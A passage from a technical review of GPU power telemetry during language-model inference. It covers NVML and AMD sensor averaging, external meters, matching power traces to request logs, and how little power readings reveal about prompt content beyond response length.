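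They then timed two operations on an NVIDIA B300, changing only the weights, which were 16-bit numbers. The grouped operation multiplies each of eight batches of rows by its own weight matrix, as a layer with eight experts would. The dense operation multiplies the same total number of rows by a single weight matrix.

| Weights | Grouped | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normal distribution | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
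| Random, uniform distribution | 31.7 ms | 25.8 ms |
| Random signs, one magnitude | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
| One repeated value | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

Zeros cut the grouped time by 39% and the dense time by 21%. Times for the two kinds of fully random weights differed by only 2% in the grouped operation and about 4% in the dense one. A repeated value made the grouped operation much faster but hardly changed the dense time. A simple count of bit flips wouldn't predict that difference.

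Throttling is a plausible explanation, but Tao and colleagues didn't test it. They recorded neither power nor clock speed, and each figure is the median of only five timed calls in a single run. In a separate stress test, B300s near their 1.1-kilowatt limit slowed from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and throughput fell with the clock. That test varied matrix size, so it shows how the GPU responds to the limit but not that the different weights triggered throttling.

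### From bench matrices to real prompts

A new prompt is a much smaller change than the ones in these experiments. Most of the experiments changed both matrices, and the Olmo test changed the weights. A language model's weights are fixed, so a new prompt changes only the activations, the numbers the model computes from the text at each layer. Attention also multiplies activations by each other, but for short prompts that is a small part of the arithmetic.

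Activations from different prompts are also statistically alike. Normalisation steps in each layer rescale them to a standard size, so two ordinary prompts produce different numbers with a similar mix of sizes and signs. The closest bench comparisons are therefore between two random matrices, such as changing the spread, which made no significant difference to power, or switching between the two kinds of random weights, which changed the time by 2–4%. The 67% figure comes from comparing random numbers with a constant, and no two ordinary prompts differ in that way.

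A prompt that repeats the same token a thousand times might come closer to the bench conditions, because many rows of the activation matrix would be nearly identical, much like the repeated patterns that lowered power in those experiments. An observer might be able to detect such a prompt, but that wouldn't help them tell one ordinary sentence from another.

A difference should be easiest to find in prefill, which can push the GPU to its power limit. *One Simple Trick for Improving the Performance of Energy-Limited Local Inference* (2026) describes this kind of throttling during real inference on local machines, where the clock dropped under dense computation. In the earlier example, a GPU running an 8-billion-parameter model draws 600 watts for 40 milliseconds to process a 1,000-token prompt. If the values in two prompts of equal length changed power by 2%, which is probably an overestimate,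 the difference would be 12 watts for 40 milliseconds. On a throttled GPU, it would instead be up to 0.8 milliseconds of extra time, the same as adding 20 tokens to the prompt. An observer who didn't know the exact prompt length couldn't tell whether the extra time came from different values or a longer prompt.

The limit may also be higher for such a short burst. Liu and colleagues found that a B200 coming out of idle can draw about 1,100 watts for the first few hundred milliseconds, although its sustained limit is 1,000 watts. A brief prefill could finish before the lower limit applies.

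In decode, where arithmetic used less than 1% of the energy in the same example, the effect should be far smaller. Even the factor of 1.88 between zeros and the worst-case values would add only 0.7% to the total, or about 3 watts. A 2% difference in the arithmetic would add less than 0.1 watts, and if moving operands inside the processor made that ten times larger, it would still be under 1 watt. For comparison, Gregersen and colleagues sometimes saw power shift by up to 10 watts when they moved the same test to another virtual machine, which they attributed to differences between individual GPUs.

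Measurements from running models suggest a similar scale. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang and colleagues found that replacing 16-bit weights with 4-bit ones lowered mean power from 576 to 505 watts. Changing the precision of the KV cache, whose contents depend on the text, lowered it only from 574 to 559 watts. Both changes altered the amount of data the GPU moved and the bit values. New text of the same length changes only the bit values, so its effect should be smaller still.

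A small power difference is also unlikely to change how long decode takes. Liu and colleagues note that operations that make little use of the tensor cores rarely reach the power limit. Decode time also depends little on the clock. *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling* (Maliakel, Ilager and Brandic, 2025) reports that lowering a GPU's clock from 2,842 to 180 MHz lengthened inference by only 1–6%, because memory-bound decode made up 77–91% of the time. If different values changed the clock by 1%, the effect on decode time would be negligible.

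None of these bench experiments used activations recorded from a language model, so the estimates for real prompts are extrapolations. Testing them would require running many different texts with the same number of input and output tokens through one model, in random order and at a fixed clock. The test would be whether power varied more between texts than between repeats of the same text. The closest evidence is Fu and colleagues' work on recurrent state, where the stored numbers came from real text and still left a usable trace in the power readings.

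## What the power sensors report: calibration studies

Software on a data-centre GPU usually gets a new power value about ten times a second, whereas the estimates so far are for an observer who can read power at any moment. Each value may be an average over the whole of the last second or over only a quarter of the time since the previous value. NVIDIA documents little of this, so researchers have worked it out by making GPUs draw power in known patterns and comparing the patterns with the readings.

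### From supply current to a number on screen

Most NVIDIA GPUs measure their own power with shunt resistors, which sit in the path of the supply current and have a very low, known resistance. A monitoring chip measures the voltage across the resistor, which gives the current and therefore the power. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, took apart a gaming card, the RTX 2060 Super, and found resistors of 0.005 ohms. A current of 10 amps from a 12-volt supply (120 watts) would produce 50 millivolts across one of them.

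The firmware averages these measurements over a period called the averaging window, and a new value appears once every update period. A monitoring program polls the driver for the latest value. McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, point out that the sensor, the driver and the monitoring program all run on their own schedules. A poll returns the last published value, however old, and doesn't trigger a new measurement. Arafa, ElWazir and colleagues (2020), in *Verified Instruction-Level Energy Consumption Measurement for NVIDIA GPUs*, polled NVML (NVIDIA's interface for these readings) about 2,000 times a second, so many of the values they received were repeats.

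The averaging window can be shorter than the update period. If a GPU publishes a value every 100 milliseconds but averages power over only 25 of those milliseconds, the power drawn during the other 75 doesn't affect any reading, and polling faster doesn't help.

### Testing the sensors with a square wave

Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations. Their test program alternates between a long chain of multiplications and additions, which draws a lot of power, and sleep, which draws little, so the true power follows a square wave. The length of the chain sets how long the high state lasts, and the number of processors in use sets how much power the GPU draws during it. Where they had physical access to the GPU, they also put a meter between it and the power supply and recorded the meter's readings 5,000 times a second.

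The researchers measured the sensor's update period by switching the load rapidly and timing how long each reading stayed the same. The median was 20 milliseconds on a V100 and 101 milliseconds on the newer A100.

To measure the averaging window, the researchers set the period of the square wave close to the update period. A reading that averages the whole period always contains equal amounts of high and low power, so the reported value should stay flat, halfway between the two. It did on an RTX 3090, another gaming card. On the A100, the readings swung up and down because each one covered only part of the period and the wave slowly drifted relative to the sensor. The researchers then simulated sensors with different windows. The window that best reproduced the real readings was 100 milliseconds for the RTX 3090 and 25 milliseconds for the A100.

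The A100's sensor therefore measures only a quarter of the run time, as does the H100's. In one demonstration, an A100 ran the same work four times in 325 milliseconds, and the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. Users can't avoid this by timing their work, because the sensor's cycle begins when the machine boots and software can't synchronise with it.

At constant load, most of the GPUs reported power within 5% of the external meter. NVIDIA had documented an accuracy of 5 watts, but the error grew in proportion to the power, as it would if resistor tolerance caused it. At 700 watts, a 5% error is 35 watts. The error differs between cards, even of the same model, but is consistent on any one card, so comparing two tasks on the same GPU works well.

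When estimating output length from energy, an observer can cancel the sensor's error by calibrating on the victim's own GPU, but not by calibrating on another GPU of the same model.

Random noise is a smaller problem, at least on an idle GPU. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) reports standard deviations in idle power readings below 0.08 watts on an A100, 0.17 on an H100 and 1.5 on an L40S. On the first two, noise is low enough that a steady difference of one watt would be detectable, which is about the most that different text of the same length might cause during decode. Power fluctuates more on a busy GPU, though, and low noise doesn't help detect an event that falls between two averaging windows.

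### Why papers disagree about NVML

Recent papers variously describe NVML's power readings as updating every millisecond, averaging about 100 milliseconds, or averaging a full second. Much of the disagreement disappears once the GPU, the driver version and the exact field are known. These are the values that Yang and colleagues found:

| GPU | Power field | Averaging window | Update period |
|---|---|---|---|
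| Pascal and Volta generations, including V100 | Default | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| Turing generation | Default | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| A100 | Default | 25 ms | 100 ms |
| Other Ampere and Ada GPUs, such as RTX 3090 and 4090 | Instantaneous | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Other Ampere and Ada GPUs | Average | 1 second | 100 ms |
| H100 | Instantaneous | 25 ms | 100 ms |
| H100 | Average | 1 second | 100 ms |

The default power field has also changed between driver versions. On Ampere and Ada GPUs other than the A100, it gave a one-second average until March 2023, then a 100-millisecond average in driver version 530. Later drivers returned to the one-second average and added separate fields for average and instantaneous power. Two people running the same monitoring script on the same card could therefore have recorded averages over different periods if their driver versions differed.

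NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the reference for this part of NVML, agrees with most of the table. On Ampere and newer GPUs, the standard power call returns a one-second average, except on the GA100, the chip in the A100. On the GA100 and older chips, it returns what NVIDIA calls instantaneous power, though on the A100 this is an average over 25 milliseconds.

*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a test of consumer GPUs, describes its power readings as 100-millisecond averages from the default field. That is consistent with a Turing card, but on a newer consumer card with a current driver, the same field would report a one-second average.

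The claim that the sensor updates every millisecond is harder to defend. In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) polled A100s every millisecond and described this as NVML's documented minimum update interval. NVIDIA's documentation for the power call gives no such interval, and at the update rate Yang and colleagues measured, NVML would have returned each value about 100 times in a row. This matters little for the longest prompts, which took seconds to process. But the shortest had 256 tokens, which an A100 can probably process in under 50 milliseconds, and Ruf and Detyniecki ran each length only once, so the sensor could have missed that prompt completely.

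NVML can also return a buffer of recent, timestamped power, clock and utilisation samples. NVIDIA recommends this buffer for getting higher-frequency data with less overhead than repeated polling. Yang and colleagues tested the command-line tool nvidia-smi, not the buffer, so their figures don't show how finely the buffer records power.

Newer hardware doesn't necessarily report power more accurately. On the GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one package, Yang and colleagues found that the "instantaneous" GPU power reading included the CPU's power, and that the sensor measured GPU activity for only 20 of every 100 milliseconds. Testing each machine is the safest course. WattAMeter, an open-source logger described in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), includes benchmarks for choosing a polling rate.

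### The energy counter

NVML also has a cumulative energy counter, which gives a running total in millijoules. Subtracting the total at the start of a request from the total at the end gives the energy used in between, without adding up power readings. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, relied on the counter for H100 and H200 GPUs because a one-second power average can't resolve a short decode. They also polled power every 50 milliseconds, but only as a smoothed check.

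A total in millijoules isn't necessarily accurate to the millijoule. *Kareus* (2026), which describes a system for saving energy in model training, puts NVML's sampling interval at about 100 milliseconds and repeats each piece of work for five seconds to get a stable energy figure. If the counter were 100 milliseconds out of date on a GPU drawing 400 watts, it would be 40 joules short, the energy of about 21 tokens in the H100 example.

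The counter may also have the same gaps as the power readings. Yang and colleagues tested the power fields, so their study doesn't show whether the H100's counter includes the 75% of run time that the instantaneous field leaves out. If the counter adds up the same partial samples, it would be accurate for a long, steady decode but could miss or overcount a burst of prefill.

### AMD's faster counter

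McDaniel and colleagues ran similar square waves on two AMD processors, the MI250X GPU used in the Frontier supercomputer and the MI300A, which combines a CPU and a GPU. Both have an energy counter that refreshes every millisecond.

Their power readings are much slower than that because the firmware smooths them. When the load alternated between one second on and one second off, the MI250X's reported power never reached the true maximum because it took several seconds to catch up. The MI300A's took about half a second. When the researchers instead calculated power by dividing each increase in the energy counter by the time since the previous reading, changes appeared in only a few milliseconds.

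The monitoring software couldn't quite keep up with the counter, partly because it was recording 24 sensors on each node. It began to miss changes when the square wave's period fell below about 4 milliseconds on the MI250X, and at longer periods on the MI300A. A 5-millisecond decode step would be just long enough to detect on the MI250X, but only if power rose and fell noticeably within each step, as it does in a square wave. Power during decode might not vary that way.

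Each reading also covers an entire package, which means two GPU dies on the MI250X and the CPU, GPU and memory together on the MI300A. McDaniel and colleagues compared the counter with separate sensors on Frontier's circuit boards, which update every 100 milliseconds. Power from the counter was about 9% lower, as they expected. The board sensors measure power before a voltage conversion that loses some of it, so the two readings can differ even when both are accurate.

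### External meters and current clamps

An external meter avoids the firmware's averaging. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source meter with less than €100 of components that measures voltage and current 20,000 times a second. A graphics card draws power from supply cables and also draws up to 75 watts from the slot it plugs into, so the researchers modified a slot adapter to measure that part too.

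Even this meter gives noisier readings at higher speeds. With a small, steady load, the standard deviation was 0.72 watts at full speed and 0.16 watts when the readings were averaged down to 1,000 a second.

Van der Vlugt and colleagues compared the meter with NVML while an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada ran a program for about two seconds. The meter recorded power jumping to 95 watts, then climbing to about 120 as the clock sped up, with brief dips between batches of work. NVML's instantaneous readings followed the general level reasonably well but missed the dips. Its average readings responded too slowly to measure the program's energy accurately. On an AMD W7700, the built-in readings closely matched the meter's.

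A current clamp is easier to install because it senses the magnetic field around a cable without interrupting the circuit. To check NVML's readings on an NVIDIA TITAN V, Arafa and colleagues used a clamp on the 12-volt supply, a shunt resistor for the slot and an oscilloscope for the voltages. A clamp alone misses the power from the slot and doesn't measure voltage, which van der Vlugt and colleagues warn can shift under load. These errors affect energy measurements more than timing, so a clamp can help tell workloads apart, as in Kimpson's inspection scheme, even if it doesn't measure energy precisely.

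### Temperature, clock speed and utilisation

Temperature changes far too slowly to follow individual tokens, but it can roughly indicate how busy the GPU has recently been. It also affects power, because a warmer chip leaks more current. In *Kareus*, the software pauses for five seconds between tests so that the GPU can cool below 32°C and heat from one test doesn't bias the next. The same bias could make the second of two identical responses appear to use more energy.

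Clock speed is most useful when a GPU is throttled. Utilisation is normally the share of a recent period of up to a second during which the GPU was running anything at all, so it is close to 100% in both prefill and decode.

NVIDIA's nvidia-smi manual also lists separate power readings for the GPU's memory. They come in the same two forms as the main reading, a one-second average and the last measured value. On GPUs that support them, they might help distinguish memory-bound decode from prefill.

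### What happens to a 5-millisecond token

The H100 in the earlier example produces a token every 4.8 milliseconds, so most built-in readings cover several tokens:

| Reading | Tokens per reading |
|---|---|
| One-second average | 208 |
| 100 ms average | 21 |
| 25 ms average, updated every 100 ms | 5 measured, 16 skipped |
| 20 ms average | 4 |
| 1 ms energy counter | about 5 readings per token |
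| External meter, 50 microseconds | 96 readings per token |

Suppose generating one token took 1% more power than generating its neighbours, an extra 4 watts for 4.8 milliseconds. A 100-millisecond average would rise by 0.19 watts and would not show which of the 21 tokens caused the increase.

The prefill burst is larger, at 600 watts for 40 milliseconds, but the H100's instantaneous field can still miss it. If a request arrives at a random moment, the whole burst falls in the 75-millisecond gap between averaging windows 35% of the time. Another 15% of the time, the burst fills the 25-millisecond window and the reading shows the full 600 watts. In the remaining 50% of cases, the window includes only part of the burst, and the reading averages it with idle or decode power. The same prompt could therefore produce a tall peak, a small one or none.

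A sensor that averages over the full 100 milliseconds always includes the burst but may not show a peak. If prefill starts at the beginning of a window, the sensor averages 40 milliseconds at 600 watts with 60 milliseconds at the decode level of 400 watts, and reports 480 watts. If prefill comes at the end of the window, after 60 milliseconds of idling at 140 watts, the reading is 324 watts. The next reading, at the decode level, is higher, so the trace seems to climb steadily without a peak.

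This kind of averaging preserves the total energy, provided the windows leave no gaps. For example, an 11-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt needs 10 decode steps. Prefill and decode together last 88 milliseconds and use 31 joules more than idling would. A one-second average would show this as a bump about 31 watts high and a second long. A 21-token answer would give a bump of 43 watts, so the height still carries information about length. But a 1,700-token prompt with a one-token answer would also add 31 watts, and the observer couldn't tell it from the first case because the average combines prefill and decode into one number.

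The observer also has to keep recording after the response ends, because the one-second average lags behind. Stopping immediately after the 500-token response would miss about 130 of its 979 joules. On an H100, the observer may not be able to recover the energy even by recording for longer. Yang and colleagues describe the average field as a running average of the instantaneous one. If so, it has the same gaps, which cover 75% of the running time.

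Power readings still give a good estimate of duration for long responses. With a reading every 100 milliseconds, the start and end of a response each appear up to 100 milliseconds late. The two delays partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 40 milliseconds, or eight or nine tokens. That is under 2% of a 500-token response but most of an 11-token one. A sensor without gaps can reduce this error if the observer knows the decode and idle power levels. If those are 400 and 140 watts, a last reading of 270 watts, halfway between them, would suggest that the response ended halfway through the window.

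This calculation is less precise on real GPUs, because their power takes time to fall to idle. On the RTX 4000 Ada, the fall took more than a second. When Arafa and colleagues ran a 0.28-second program on their TITAN V, power took 22 seconds to rise and gradually return to idle. An observer has to look for the first drop after decode and ignore the slow decline that follows.

Repeating a workload can recover some of the information lost in a single run. Yang and colleagues found that the measured energy of a load with a 100-millisecond cycle varied by up to 30% on an A100, depending on how the load lined up with the sensor. Adding a few 25-millisecond delays between repetitions moved different parts of the cycle into the averaging window and brought the variation below 5%. Across nine ordinary GPU programs, their full procedure of repeating the work, staggering it and correcting for the sensor's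 delay reduced the average energy error from 39% to 5%. An experimenter can use this procedure on a request that produces the same output every time, but someone monitoring a stranger's response can't, because they observe it only once.

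## Power matched to request logs: single-request experiments

An operator with the request log knows when each response began and ended without inferring it from the power trace. Even a slow sensor is then useful, because the operator can add up the energy used between those times. In single-request experiments, energy has followed the number of output tokens very closely. Nobody has shown that energy also separates correct answers from wrong ones, or refusals from ordinary replies, when the responses are equally long.

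### How to match the two records

The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the power readings and the request log on the same clock.
2. Mark three times from the log: the start of prefill, the first output token and the end of the response.
3. Measure the GPU's idle power and subtract it from every reading.
4. Estimate the power at each marked time by interpolating between the readings on either side.
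5. Integrate, which means multiplying power by time over each short interval and adding up the results.

In *Towards Green AI*, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) carried out the first two steps with two processes running side by side. One sampled the power of an NVIDIA A10 every 100 milliseconds and timestamped each reading, while the other ran the model and timestamped each token. Hazy Research's *Telemetry Overview*, the documentation for a Stanford benchmarking tool, describes a simpler version in which one program streams readings every 50 milliseconds and another selects those between the start and end of each query.

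A program hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting for the result, so its timestamps could mark a response as finished while the GPU is still calculating. In *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of generating several candidate answers to one question, the program waits for the GPU to finish before it reads the energy counter.

For the third step, Wang, Xiao and colleagues averaged the GPU's idle power over the ten seconds before each run. They then calculated:

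E = ∫ max(P(t) − P_idle, 0) dt

Here P(t) is the power at time t, and "max" replaces any negative difference with zero. The result is the energy the request added. *Sample Count Is Not Enough* does not subtract idle energy.

For short requests, whether the energy figure includes idle power can matter more than anything the model does. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured the power of a GPU that had a model loaded but nothing to run. This idle power accounted for a median of 79% of the energy in single requests with ten output tokens. An energy figure that includes it mostly measures how long the request took, which is already in the log.

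The idle reading also has to come from the same machine as the request measurement. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues found that H100s with a model loaded idled at 126 watts on most of their hosts but 78 watts on another. Subtracting the wrong figure would change the calculated energy of a ten-second response by 485 joules.

Suppose a response ends 37 milliseconds after a reading of 400 watts, and the next reading, 100 milliseconds after the first, is 270 watts. Interpolating between the readings gives an estimated 352 watts at the end of the response, so the last 37 milliseconds used about 14 joules. Ignoring those milliseconds would leave out the energy of seven tokens on the H100 in the earlier example.

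An energy counter replaces the last two steps with a subtraction, but only if it updates often enough. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) read the counter immediately before decode and immediately after the last token. It generated at least 200 tokens per run, which took about two seconds, so that the counter would update several times, and it repeated every setting ten times. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured requests as short as 25 milliseconds by averaging over five runs. Those five runs last about 126 milliseconds in total, little more than one update interval if the counter refreshes every 100 milliseconds, so their shortest measurements are the least certain.

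### What a 50-millisecond clock error does

The H100 in the earlier example idles at 140 watts, draws 600 watts during 40 milliseconds of prefill, and draws 400 watts during decode. Suppose the request log is 50 milliseconds out of step with the power log. The operator then adds up power over the right length of time but in the wrong place:

| Position of the window | 200 ms response | 10 s response |
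|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 J above idle | 2,608 J above idle |
| 50 ms too early | 47 J (−22%) | 2,595 J (−0.5%) |
| 50 ms too late | 39 J (−35%) | 2,587 J (−0.8%) |

Both errors are undercounts because the misplaced window swaps busy time for idle time. The late window loses more because it misses prefill, when power is highest. (This ignores the slow fall to idle on real GPUs, which would let a late window recover some of the loss.)

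For the ten-second response, the clock error changes the measured energy by far less than the 485 joules that a wrong idle reading could add or remove.

A longer response does not help separate prefill energy from decode energy when the measurement window is mistimed. If a 40-millisecond prefill window starts 50 milliseconds too early, it contains only idle time, so prefill appears to add no energy instead of 18 joules. If the window starts 50 milliseconds too late, it contains only decode and gives 10 joules.

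An operator can correct a constant offset between the power readings and the request log by sending a few long requests to an idle GPU and finding the shift that best aligns the rises in power with the logged start times. An offset that varies between requests is harder to correct because no single shift removes it. Luo, Li and colleagues made a varying offset less likely in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) by reading the GPU, CPU and whole-server sensors within one timing loop.

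### How closely energy follows output length

Wang, Xiao and colleagues got their figure of 1.72 joules per token from a straight-line fit that accounted for 99.9% of the variation in energy.

Vellaisamy and colleagues fitted a similar line, with a fixed cost for each request and a further cost for each decode step. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, answering one request at a time on an H200, the fixed cost was 12.1 joules and each token added 2.16 joules. Running the formula backwards shows how well energy would reveal length:

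| Actual output tokens | Measured energy | Estimate from the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 J | 6 tokens |
| 128 | 301 J | 134 tokens |
| 512 | 1,117 J | 511 tokens |

The estimate is very good for the longest response and poor for the shortest. These results overstate its accuracy, because Vellaisamy and colleagues fitted the line to the same three lengths. They also warn against extending the line to very long outputs, where each step uses more energy because the KV cache has grown.

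Solovyeva and Castor followed that growth token by token. They ran ten models on programming tasks and plotted the energy used for each token in a response. Energy peaked sharply at the first token because it included prefill, then dropped and rose slowly for the rest of the response. With CodeLlama-7B, the last token of a 2,000-token response used about 20% more energy than the first decode token.

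A decode token used about 5.2 joules, which takes at least 35 milliseconds at the A10's 150-watt limit, so the logger took roughly one reading for every three tokens. These figures therefore aren't really separate power measurements for each token. Each is mostly the token's duration multiplied by an average power, so the gradual rise largely reflects slower steps.

Prompt length also changed the starting energy per token. CodeLlama-7B began decoding at about 5.2 joules per token after a short prompt and 7.7 after a prompt of about 5,500 tokens, an increase of 49%. The increase for Phi4-4B was only 1.3%.

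Part of the difference comes from the KV cache. CodeLlama-7B stores about 512 KB per token, four times as much as Llama-3.1-8B. Rereading the cache for a 5,500-token prompt should add about 21% to the model's memory traffic, so the measured 49% suggests that the software also handled the cache inefficiently. An observer who had calibrated on short prompts would overestimate the length of an answer to a long prompt by about half.

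### Prompt length and the energy of prefill

For ordinary chat, processing the prompt (prefill) adds little to the energy used. Prefill made up between 0.1% and 3.4% of the energy across the code-generation tasks that Solovyeva and Castor ran. But when they gave the models 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of code and asked for ten tokens back, its share rose to between 65% and 84%.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that prompt length had almost no effect on energy use. They kept the response at 256 tokens and lengthened the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens, and the total stayed within 2% of 440 joules. It should have risen more than that. Judging by their fit of energy to model size, the model had about 7 billion parameters. An A100 running at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second would need 92 milliseconds to process 2,048 tokens with such a model, which should have added at least 20 joules,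 or about 5%. Either the sensor missed part of prefill or the server reused cached results from earlier runs.

The same doubt hangs over part of the October 2026 study by Ruf and Detyniecki. They sampled an A100's power between markers for the start of prefill and the first token, with prompts of up to about 112,000 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B at that length, they report:

| Software | Prefill time | Prefill energy |
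|---|---|---|
| Standard Hugging Face library | 25.5 s | 7,600 J |
| vLLM | 3.5 s | 1,005 J |

The vLLM figures can't describe a full prefill on one A100. Processing 112,000 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, not counting the comparisons between tokens. Doing that in 3.54 seconds would require 506 trillion operations per second, well above the chip's peak of 312 trillion. Each measurement followed a warm-up pass, so vLLM may have reused cached results for the same prompt, the problem Ma and colleagues ran into.

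The Hugging Face figure is believable. Counting the comparisons between tokens, it implies about 200 trillion operations per second. With Hugging Face, an output token used roughly 150 to 230 times as much energy as an input token, so a 112,000-token prompt used about as much energy as 500 output tokens. Solovyeva and Castor's figures for Deepseek-Coder-6.7B on a different GPU imply a ratio of about 220. Ruf and Detyniecki also report ratios of 750 to 850 for vLLM, but those depend on the doubtful prefill measurements.

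### Reasoning switched on and off

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and users can often switch this off. Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B with this working on and off, on a server with two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. They gave the model one problem at a time from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and MATH-500, an easier set. A logger read the GPUs' energy counters ten times a second.

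| Problems | Reasoning | GPU energy per token | Tokens per problem | Whole-server energy per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | On | 17,531 mJ | 10,506 | 313.2 kJ |
| AIME | Off | 17,501 mJ | 5,991 | 178.2 kJ |
| MATH-500 | On | 17,505 mJ | 1,800 | 53.6 kJ |
| MATH-500 | Off | 17,449 mJ | 1,488 | 44.2 kJ |

With reasoning on, the model produced 75% more tokens per AIME problem and 21% more per MATH-500 problem, but energy per token rose by only 0.2% and 0.3%, respectively. Differences that small could easily be chance, because energy per token varied by up to 0.7% when Wang, Singh and colleagues ran the same model three times with the same settings on an H200.

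The 17.5 joules per token is much higher than in the other experiments because the model is larger, it ran on two GPUs, and the total includes idle power. Together the GPUs drew about 840 watts and produced about 48 tokens per second, or 17.5 joules per token. Reasoning did not noticeably change the power draw or the token rate.

Reasoning did make responses take longer. At 48 tokens per second, an average AIME response took about 219 seconds with reasoning and 125 without. An observer watching the power would notice the extra minute and a half of decode, but couldn't tell from it whether the model was reasoning or writing a long essay. On MATH-500 the average difference was only about 6.5 seconds, which would be hard to spot in a single response unless the observer knew the problem.

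The two modes may also have produced rather similar text, since a model that writes nearly 6,000 tokens with reasoning off is still writing out a lot of mathematics. The experiment is good evidence that the reasoning setting doesn't alter power by itself, but the text it compares is mathematical in both modes.

Wang, Singh and colleagues reached the same result with a different method. They built a formula that predicts a server's average power from its hardware, the model, the number of active requests and the length of the text. They left out a term for reasoning mode because adding it made the formula's predictions for new runs worse.

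On a busy server, long reasoning can raise energy per token, partly because it forces the server to use smaller batches. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B used 2.1 times as much energy per token in problem solving as in conversation when each task ran at its largest possible batch size. A request running alone wouldn't show the batching effect.

### What becomes visible, and what the log already contains

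Most of what a power trace reveals about a single response is in an ordinary request log too, usually in a more exact form:

| Property of the response | In the power trace | In an ordinary request log |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Duration and energy of decode | Exact number of output tokens |
| End of prefill | Drop from a peak, if the sensor catches it | Time of the first token |
| Stall during decode | Dip towards idle | Later completion, with no cause or position |
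| Long reasoning | Long stretch of decode | High token count |
| Tool call | Low power between two bursts | Gap between two requests |

Stalls are the clearest exception. Suppose the GPU pauses for half a second in the middle of the 500-token response from the earlier example. The log would record 2.9 seconds instead of 2.4, just as it would if generation were slightly slower throughout, but the power trace would dip during the pause.

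Tool calls are easier to see because they can last much longer. Luo and colleagues had the model fix 50 real software bugs as an agent that could run commands, read files and edit code between responses. The two GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model was writing and about 150 while it waited for a tool.

The power trace doesn't identify the tool. Shell commands made up 47% of the calls and file reads 25%, and the GPUs idled during both. An agent's own log may well include the tool's name. The Hazy Research tool, for example, records the tools called in each turn, along with the token counts and energy.

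### Checking a log against the electricity

The serving software writes the request log and can miscount. Power readings provide a rough physical check on the log because every decode step uses energy.

Suppose the log reports 500 output tokens for a request on the example H100, but decode used 1,910 joules, enough for 1,000. The difference might come from hidden reasoning tokens that the log doesn't count, a failed attempt that the server repeated, or another program on the same GPU. The operator couldn't identify the cause from energy alone, but would know to look for one. The check can also catch logs that report too much work. The doubtful vLLM prefill figures failed a version of it because the reported work was more than the chip could have done in the time.

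The expected energy has to be calibrated on the same model, GPU, software and context length. An operator who calibrated CodeLlama-7B on short prompts would suspect hidden tokens every time someone sent a long one. The check is also too coarse to catch small errors. The formula Wang, Singh and colleagues used to predict average power had a median error of 2.7%, even on the runs used to fit it. An equally accurate check on energy would miss a discrepancy of ten tokens in 500.

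NVIDIA's *GPU Telemetry & Power-Efficiency Metrics Dataflow* describes how AIPerf, a benchmarking program, combines energy readings with token counts to calculate output tokens per joule over a whole run. A sudden fall in this ratio, with the same mix of requests, would suggest that the GPUs were doing work missing from the request log.

GPU readings don't cover the whole server, though. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the GPUs used only 55–59% of the server's power, and the CPUs stayed active while tools ran. A check based on GPU power alone would miss unlogged work on the CPUs.

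### Topic, language and correctness at equal length

Many of the best-controlled experiments can't show whether content matters, because the researchers deliberately removed it. Vellaisamy and colleagues used random tokens as prompts in their main tests and stopped the models from ending their outputs early. Ruf and Detyniecki repeated a passage of text until it reached the required length, reasoning that attention performs the same operations whatever the tokens mean. Both choices make sense for measuring energy, but they rely on the assumption that content has no effect.

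Experiments with real prompts have mostly compared responses of different lengths. Adamska, Smirnova and colleagues (2025), in *Green Prompting*, sent 297,000 requests to three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Energy had a correlation of 0.9 with response length, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and between 0.08 and 0.19 with prompt length.

Adamska and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a prompt affects energy use more than its length does. With Mistral 7B, question-answering prompts containing "explain" used 809 joules on average, compared with 313 for those containing "classify". But they attribute the difference to longer responses, and they didn't compare the keywords at equal response length. The keyword is weak even as an indirect clue, since the standard deviation for "classify" was 361 joules, more than its average.

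Emoji had a similar but smaller effect. Vicuna 7B used them in over 40% of its replies, and those replies tended to take slightly more energy to generate because a single emoji takes several tokens. Sometimes the model repeated one emoji until it reached the token limit.

The same message can lead to very different energy use. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) measured 10,000 replies to a user's "thank you" on an H100. The replies used an average of 727 joules of GPU energy each, with a standard deviation of 346 joules. The last message was always a thank-you, but the earlier conversation and the length of the reply varied, so it would have been hard to recognise a thank-you from the energy used.

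*LLM-PowerTrace* provides the closest thing to a controlled test of whether topic affects power. Its formula has no term for subject matter, yet it predicted average power with a median error of 4.6% in nine runs where the models wrote freely in response to chat, programming and mathematics prompts. Topic therefore probably changed average power by no more than a few percent in typical cases. However, the servers were processing many requests at once, so the result sets only a loose limit on the effect for a single response.

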